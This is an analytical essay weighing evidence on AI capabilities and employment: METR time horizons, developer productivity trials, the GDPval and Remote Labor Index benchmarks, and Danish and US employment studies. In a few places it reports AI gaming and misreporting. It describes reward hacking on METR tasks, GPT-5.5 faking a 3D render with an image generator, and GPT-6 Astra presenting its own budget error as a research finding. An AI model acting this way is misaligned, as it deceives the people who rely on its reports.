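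One of the report's cautions seems too strong. In a technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks fall below 25% on four-hour tasks. They also write that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20–30 minutes, but METR's curve can't fit all three figures. From 30 minutes to 150 minutes, task length doubles 2.32 times and the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to zero, or by 0.60 per doubling. Four hours is another 0.68 doublings, which lowers the log-odds to −0.41, a success rate of 40%. At that rate, success doesn't fall to 25% until tasks take about nine hours. Using 20 minutes instead of 30 gives a four-hour success rate of 42%.

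Agents may well have done worse on the few tasks near four hours than the fitted curve predicts. Even so, the report's wording suggests that success rates drop sharply just beyond the time horizon, whereas the curve declines gradually. A manager who believed in the sharp drop would be too quick to rule out agents for half-day tasks.

### What happened in 2026

METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, days before the report came out. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated 50% horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

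| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

These shifts made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. So the seven-month figure was still correct as a long-run average when the report came out, but recent growth was much faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or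 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taken up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

The next big jump came within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR, after correcting a statistical error on 3 March, put the new model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had noted that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and had guessed 24 to allow for faster recent progress. By early March that guess already seemed much too low, as Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump was very uncertain.

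At an 80% success rate, the longest published time horizon in early 2026 was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. That was still longer than the roughly 40 minutes expected from the seven-month doubling trend.

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that even the enlarged set was close to saturation. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) based its autumn assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on information from Anthropic and on one difficult task, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

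On 20 November, METR published a longer and harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but it is presumably 50%, because at 80% success, going from 70 minutes early in the year to 40 hours would have taken about five doublings in nine months, roughly twice the reported pace.

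Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. The trend had become nearly twice as fast, but readers of either article would think it had barely changed.

The new set also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results good enough to use. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

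This fits an earlier finding by the research group Epoch AI. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can therefore reward a model automatically for correct ones. Much office work has no such check. Good programmers also spend part of the day deciding what to build, which the time horizon hardly measures.

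### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest part of the measurement is the data on how long tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the times for the other 26. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Timing a week-long task properly means paying several specialists for a week each, and some of them will fail to finish the task.

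Leaving out the failures also introduces an error. Suppose two people finish a task in one and four hours, while a third gives up after eight. METR's method gives two hours, although the third attempt suggests that the task is harder than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

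A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the 2027 projection by eight months at the old pace or four at the new one. That is tolerable for a forecast that names only a year. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong.

METR also has to decide which successes are legitimate. An agent may pass an automatic test without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a fault in the scoring. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review them before it settles the scores. Some of the tasks it dropped or rewrote in January were too easy to cheat on. When a horizon depends on a few dozen long tasks, rejecting successes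 on two or three could lower it noticeably.

A more basic objection is that the same proportional increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

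This bears directly on the projection, which starts at 30 minutes and ends at about six hours. At 50% success, progress sped up on the part of the scale that Fithian found harder, although a forecaster who knew in 2025 that part of the earlier growth came from the easy stretch might reasonably have expected a slowdown. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in just under two years, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. I would not expect a measurement artefact to cause this speed-up.

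### Agents under human supervision

The agents METR tests have to finish without help, whereas a firm can have an engineer supervise them. In a hypothetical case, one engineer supervises many agents as they translate a large program into another programming language, and the job takes weeks instead of the year a whole team would have needed.

Such a result would not show that the agents had a time horizon of a year, because the engineer helped them. A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two. Much of the work can be split into pieces that many agents translate at once, and METR would count those pieces as separate, shorter tasks.

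However, the supervised result may matter more for employment than the unsupervised one. If one engineer with many agents can do what used to take a team, a firm doesn't need an agent that can work alone for a year. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what the rest of the team does instead. If the firm would otherwise have put off the rewrite because of the expense, the agents are doing work that nobody would have done.

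### Whether the projection was early, late or right

Whether AI has already met the projection depends on the success rate required. At 50%, AI had reached tasks of several hours before the report came out. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, on 19 December 2025, just after the report's cut-off. By March 2026, even the lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was above five hours. If the November update's figure of a working week is for a 50% success rate, AI has also reached the several-day tasks projected for 2030.

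The projection was for an 80% success rate, for which the evidence is less direct. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, and the best figures from early 2026 suggest a ratio closer to ten. Dividing a 40-hour week by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) instead converted models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into METR horizons. For the models that OpenAI and Google use internally, Naam's ratios imply roughly six to nine hours at 80%. A similar reconstruction for the most capable models in September gives 26.7 hours, so these conversions are rough.

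| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Report's starting point, late 2025 | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Seven-month trend by November 2026 | 8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Likely level in November 2026 | about 40 hours | about 4–9 hours |
| When the seven-month trend would reach that level | March 2028 | August 2027 to May 2028 |

So the projection was probably about 9 to 17 months too late for an 80% success rate. AI seems to have become able to do well-specified software tasks that take several hours in 2026, but it can't yet do tasks that take several days. A direct measurement at 80% could still change that estimate by several months, but only a very low result would suggest that the projection for 2027 was too optimistic.

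These dates apply to benchmark tasks. For work that employees actually gave to AI, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number is the adjusted figure as Faisal reports it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

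## Experiments on productivity and tests on real work

Agents on METR's benchmark work alone, but most people who use AI at work still do part of each task themselves. To measure how much AI helps them, researchers compare what people get done with and without it. Bengio and colleagues report that controlled studies usually show gains of 20–60%, and most workplace experiments show 15–30%, with outliers on both sides. Both ranges describe particular tasks, so neither is an estimate for a whole job or an economy.

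### Trials in writing, customer service and law

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT ran one of the best-known controlled trials in early 2023. They gave 453 university-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, a random half got access to ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time than the others, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated that half's work 18% higher.

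Some studies report time saved and others report extra output, so their percentages are easy to misread. A writer who finishes a press release in 18 minutes instead of 30 saves 40% of the time and can produce 67% more press releases per hour.

The main workplace study is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare workers who already had the assistant with those who didn't. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

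With the assistant, people two months into the job did as well as people without it who had more than six months' experience. This should make beginners more attractive to employers, which seems at odds with signs that demand for early-career workers is falling. But the assistant only advised people, whereas an AI system that answers customers by itself could remove the routine cases that beginners learn from.

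Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students four drafting tasks and randomly decided who could use GPT-4 for each. The time GPT-4 saved ranged from about 12% on a client memo to 32% on a contract. Quality improved only slightly, and not on every task.

Controlled studies probably find larger gains because researchers choose short tasks with complete instructions. At work, people also have to find out what a client wants, wait for colleagues and check facts. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of software development. If AI doubled coding speed and changed nothing else, it would save 12.5–17.5% of the total time, enough for 14–21% more output.

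These trials also tested old systems, mostly on fairly simple tasks. Beginners tend to gain most on simple tasks, but the evidence is mixed on whether more or less skilled people gain more on complex ones.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

One well-known trial found that AI slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers chose bug fixes and features they would have worked on anyway, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

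METR randomised tasks rather than people, so it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. This removes most of the noise from differences in skill, which would otherwise have obscured the effect of AI in a trial with 16 people.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

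The developers knew their code very well, and the projects were large, with high standards that nobody had fully written down. In such cases, explaining a change to the AI can take longer than making it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the ones they accepted. The result is consistent with the customer-service study, where the people who knew the work best also gained least. But it is poor evidence about programmers who are new to a project, or about the tools available now.

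METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
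| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, these figures show a large improvement for the returning developers and almost none for the new ones, although both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to participate. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

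A trial could miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will measure only 5%.

Other problems make the two trials hard to compare. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some developers abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. AI also changed the finished work, for example by adding tests or documentation that the developer would otherwise have skipped.

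*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who gained most. This doesn't solve the selection problem, because no reanalysis can include tasks that nobody submitted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. That seems right, but the trial can't show whether the true speedup was 10% or 50%. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that randomise developers rather than tasks. Randomising developers would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but might make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI.

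### What self-reported savings can show

Surveys cost much less than trials and usually show larger gains. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Both estimates can be right if people use AI for tasks that weren't worth the time before. For example, a programmer might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken a day without AI, even though few people need it.

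People who answer such a survey also have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial had just done similar tasks both ways, and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Self-reports are better evidence of how often people use AI and for which tasks. People who refuse to work without AI evidently value it, but perhaps because it makes the work less tedious rather than faster.

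### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Some researchers test what AI can do without a person's help by giving it real assignments and comparing the results with a professional's. OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by AI and one by a person.

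At launch, the experts rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also calculated that models were about 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, counting only the cost of running the models. An employer's savings would also depend on the time spent checking and redoing the work. Suppose an expert who earns $60 an hour takes six hours over a task, which costs $360, while AI produces a draft for $3.60. If checking the draft takes an hour, and half the drafts are so poor that the expert has to start again, the average cost is about $244, a saving of about a third rather than 99%. If only 15% of drafts fail, the saving rises to about two thirds.

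Scores have risen a lot since then, at least on the public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on its own extended set.

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
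| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models do worse on the extended set, by 13 to 27 points. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the public tasks or to very similar ones. The new tasks may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why Fable 5 comes last on the public tasks and first on the others. If some models were tuned this way, the scores on the extended set are a better guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

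Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score of 1,866, ten points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in third place. These scores are Elo ratings, which rank models against each other, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons, so the leading models are nearly level. The ratings don't measure how any of them compares with a person.

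AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created from jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. Three people compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a client would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on this measure.

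When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In the July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) gives the originally published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. These models came out before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

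Some of the sixfold increase came from a better test setup rather than better models. The researchers gave the newer models a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. This is still a fair way to measure what AI can do, since a firm could arrange the same.

The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. A client who had it attempt every project could therefore pay up to about $950 for each acceptable result, not counting the cost of having someone identify the acceptable ones. That is more than the average freelancer's fee. A sensible client would give it only the kinds of work it does well, so AI could take over some freelance jobs long before its average score was high.

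Finding the good results is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its verdicts matched those of human evaluators. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see the difference, but current agents are still poor at operating 3D modeling software. The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether work is good enough to sell.

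The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason not to apply time horizons measured on software tasks to other work. AI's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

The large gap between scores on the two benchmarks comes mostly from the kind of work they test. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well, while many of the freelance projects in the other benchmark need animation or 3D design. Neither benchmark covers much of the work around an assignment. In GDPval, for example, the model gets one attempt at each task, and no client changes the brief halfway through. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026)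 expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

### Tests inside Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by testing AI models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the standard they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

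An AI that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. An employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget (the limit on how much they can write), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

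Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November. But tests like these may understate how useful AI is to Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining set will always look far from automated, even as staff hand over more of their work.

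OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines the work that the company's researchers give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures imply that agents have a 50% time horizon of two to three hours in this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's benchmark.

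The averages cover very different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also gave agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March, which could account for part of the rise. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of monitoring tasks and 10% of difficult coding tasks, increasing monitoring from 26% to 72% of the delegated work would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents surely did improve, but the published rates don't show by how much.

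A firm benefits whether its agents improve or its staff learn which tasks to delegate to them. People still do much of the work, however. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in OpenAI's September figures needed a human to intervene at least once. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in OpenAI's report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

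OpenAI is also an unusual employer. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which few other firms would pay. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that many respondents see agents as a substitute for some colleagues, not just as an aid.

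### How a 25% gain can add or remove jobs

Even a perfect measurement of productivity wouldn't be enough to predict employment, which also depends on how much demand grows, as in the example of the ten translators who could do the work of twenty. Suppose 100 accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a week at $200 each, and their wages are the only cost. AI makes them 25% more productive, so each can prepare 12.5 returns a week instead of ten. The cost of a return falls by 20%, since 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and competition brings the price down to $160.

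At the old level of demand, 80 accountants would be enough. Whether the other 20 keep their jobs depends on how many more returns people buy at the lower price. Economists describe this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, written ε. If ε stays constant as the price falls, demand grows by a factor of $1.25^{\varepsilon}$. Each accountant also produces 1.25 times as much, so the number of accountants needed is

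$$L = 100 \times \frac{1.25^{\varepsilon}}{1.25} = 100 \times 1.25^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

| Elasticity | Growth in demand | Accountants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 89 |
| 1 | 25% | 100 |
| 2 | 56% | 125 |

The break-even point is an elasticity of 1, where customers spend the same total amount as before. The elasticity of demand for tax returns is probably well below that, because most people need one a year whatever it costs. Demand for software may respond much more to price, since many firms want programs they can't afford.

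In practice, the break-even elasticity is usually higher, because wages are only part of the price. If wages made up 40% of the price, a 20% fall in labour costs would lower it by only 8%. Demand would still have to grow by 25% to keep all 100 accountants employed, which would take an elasticity of about 2.7. If the firms kept the savings as profit, the price wouldn't fall and they would need only 80 accountants, unless demand grew for some other reason.

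The calculation assumes that AI makes accountants faster but doesn't replace them. If customers could use AI to prepare their own returns, demand for accountants could fall even as the number of returns grew. But people who pay less for their returns can spend the difference on something else, which creates work in other industries. Bengio and colleagues note that this kind of growth may later raise demand for labour in activities that AI hasn't automated.

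The result for one firm can also differ from the result for its industry. An accounting firm that adopts AI before its rivals can cut its prices and take their customers. It might then hire more people even if total demand for tax returns doesn't grow, while its rivals lay off more people than it hires.

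## National records of employment in Denmark and the United States

A national count of employment includes both the firms that gain customers by using AI and the rivals that lose them, so it should capture a net effect that a study of a single company can't. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites three studies for its finding of no effect on overall employment, one of Danish workers and two that use an American household survey. The studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, occupations with more and less exposure to AI, or the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. None of them directly estimates how many people would have jobs if AI didn't exist.

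### Danish chatbot users and their employers

Denmark's statistics office can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox and match the answers to official records of each employee's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used this system to find out whether people who use chatbots at work have fared differently from those who don't.

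The Danish researchers picked 11 occupations in which a chatbot could greatly speed up at least one task: teaching, journalism, software development, law, accounting, financial advice, marketing, human resources, customer support, IT support and clerical work. They chose workplaces at random and invited everyone there who did one of these jobs to take a survey. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024. About 25,000 people gave usable responses in each round, and the second round covered 7,000 workplaces. Using national records, the researchers could follow respondents from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

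Chatbots were common by then. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use them, and only 6% banned them. Among workers whose employer did nothing, 41% had used one for work. Among those whose employer encouraged use, paid for a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard then ran two difference-in-differences comparisons, both starting from November 2022. One compares workers who use chatbots with similar workers who don't, and the other compares workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't. In both, the estimated effects on earnings and hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result is the same for people who use chatbots daily and for those who report large gains, and none of the 11 occupations shows a significant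 effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't hire fewer people or lose more workers than the others.

People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from their colleagues in ambition or skill, which could distort the first comparison. The second is less prone to this problem because the employer sets the policy. A firm's age, size, productivity and other visible features explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so workplaces that encourage chatbot use are otherwise much like those that don't.

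Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI, such as teachers checking homework for signs of it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work of this kind. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

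The workplace comparison is less sensitive than the 2% limit suggests, because many people in the comparison group also used AI. Where employers encouraged chatbot use but did nothing more, 76% of workers had tried a chatbot, compared with 41% where employers did nothing. If using one reduced the demand for a worker's hours by 5%, the 35-point gap would produce a difference of only about 1.75% between the two kinds of workplace, which is too small for the study to rule out.

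The comparison would also miss job losses that adopters and their rivals share equally. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and the first adopts AI, needs 6% fewer workers per customer and wins 3% of the second firm's customers. Each firm now needs about 97 workers, so comparing them shows no difference even though six jobs have gone.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the wrong paper for its Danish result. It cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, published in PNAS. That paper uses an earlier survey of 18,000 workers to study who uses ChatGPT. Women, for instance, were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work than men in the same occupation. The paper uses the official records to describe people's age, pay and wealth before ChatGPT, and does not estimate an effect on employment.

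That estimate comes from a separate working paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which they released in April 2025 and later revised under its present title. The mistake doesn't affect the finding. However, the 2025 version ruled out average effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025), while the current version rules out only those above 2%, which is a little less reassuring.

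### Yale's measure of the occupational mix

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asked whether Americans had started moving between occupations unusually fast. If AI were replacing clerks and programmers on a large scale, these occupations should account for a shrinking share of workers. Their October 2025 study measured the change with a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The standard formula is

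$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}\right|$$

where $s_{i,0}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ at the start and $s_{i,t}$ is the share at a later date. In an economy with three occupations, it works like this:

| Occupation | Share at start | Share later | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Programmers | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

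The changes add up to 8 percentage points, and half of that is 4, so at least 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because it counts each shift twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another.

The Yale researchers compared how quickly the mix of jobs changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and in similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that the mix changed only marginally faster after ChatGPT's launch, and that the faster change had begun before the launch. They also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

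The Yale researchers note that computers and the internet took decades to have their full effect on work. A similar pace in the first three years is therefore consistent with either a mild or a very large effect in the long run.

The index also misses some changes. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, all the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would also be zero if employers replaced young programmers with older ones. If an occupation of 50,000 people disappeared from a workforce of 160 million, the index would rise by only about 0.03 points. The researchers write that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would "clearly detect if the house was burning down".

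### Chandar's study and the survey behind it

In the third study, Bharat Chandar, a researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tracked employment in exposed jobs with the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. His later review of the field, *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025), lists this study and the Yale study among four that use the survey and find at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs.

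Four similar results from one survey are weaker evidence than four from different sources. If the survey included too many employed programmers in some months, all four studies would have the same error. Their agreement does make it less likely that one team's choice of method produced the result.

The household survey is large enough to describe broad groups, but it includes few people of a given age in a given occupation. Chandar at first believed that AI had at most a minimal effect on the labour market, partly because of his own results from this survey. After seeing much larger payroll records, he came to think that AI might have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring. He still thinks the effect on total employment is small. Both can be true because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

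It is safer to say that none of the three studies detected an effect than to say, as Bengio and colleagues do, that together they show AI "had no effect on aggregate employment".

### How large an effect the studies could miss

Whether that matters depends on how large an effect must be for the studies to detect it, which few of them report. One exception is a March 2026 paper by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They measured exposure partly by what people do with Claude, giving full weight to tasks it automates and half weight to tasks it helps with. They used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% who have no measured exposure.

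The gap in unemployment between the groups hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point, so they would have seen what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. But the exposed group is a quarter of the American workforce, or roughly 40 million people, so an extra 300,000 unemployed would have been too few to detect.

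The exposed workers also earned 47% more on average than the other group before ChatGPT, and far fewer of them lost their jobs in the pandemic, so the assumption of parallel trends is less reliable here than in the Danish study.

Results become even less clear when researchers use exposure scores in place of data on actual AI use. Large language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic found Claude doing only 33% of them. Suppose half the workers in high-exposure jobs and a tenth of those in low-exposure jobs use AI, and that using it reduces employment by 5%. Employment then falls by 2.5% in the first group and 0.5% in the second. A researcher who compares the groups will find an effect of 2%, less than half the true 5%, and may not be able to distinguish it from zero.

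The Danish study avoids this problem by asking people what they use, but its data end in December 2024, when most workers who used AI were typing questions into a chatbot. An effect of 1% a year would have been hard to see after two years but would be about 10% after a decade. The biggest changes may also come when firms redesign whole processes instead of giving chatbots to their existing staff. The Yale researchers point out that about half of the use of Claude's chatbot was to assist people, while 77% of the tasks that businesses built into their own software were for automation.

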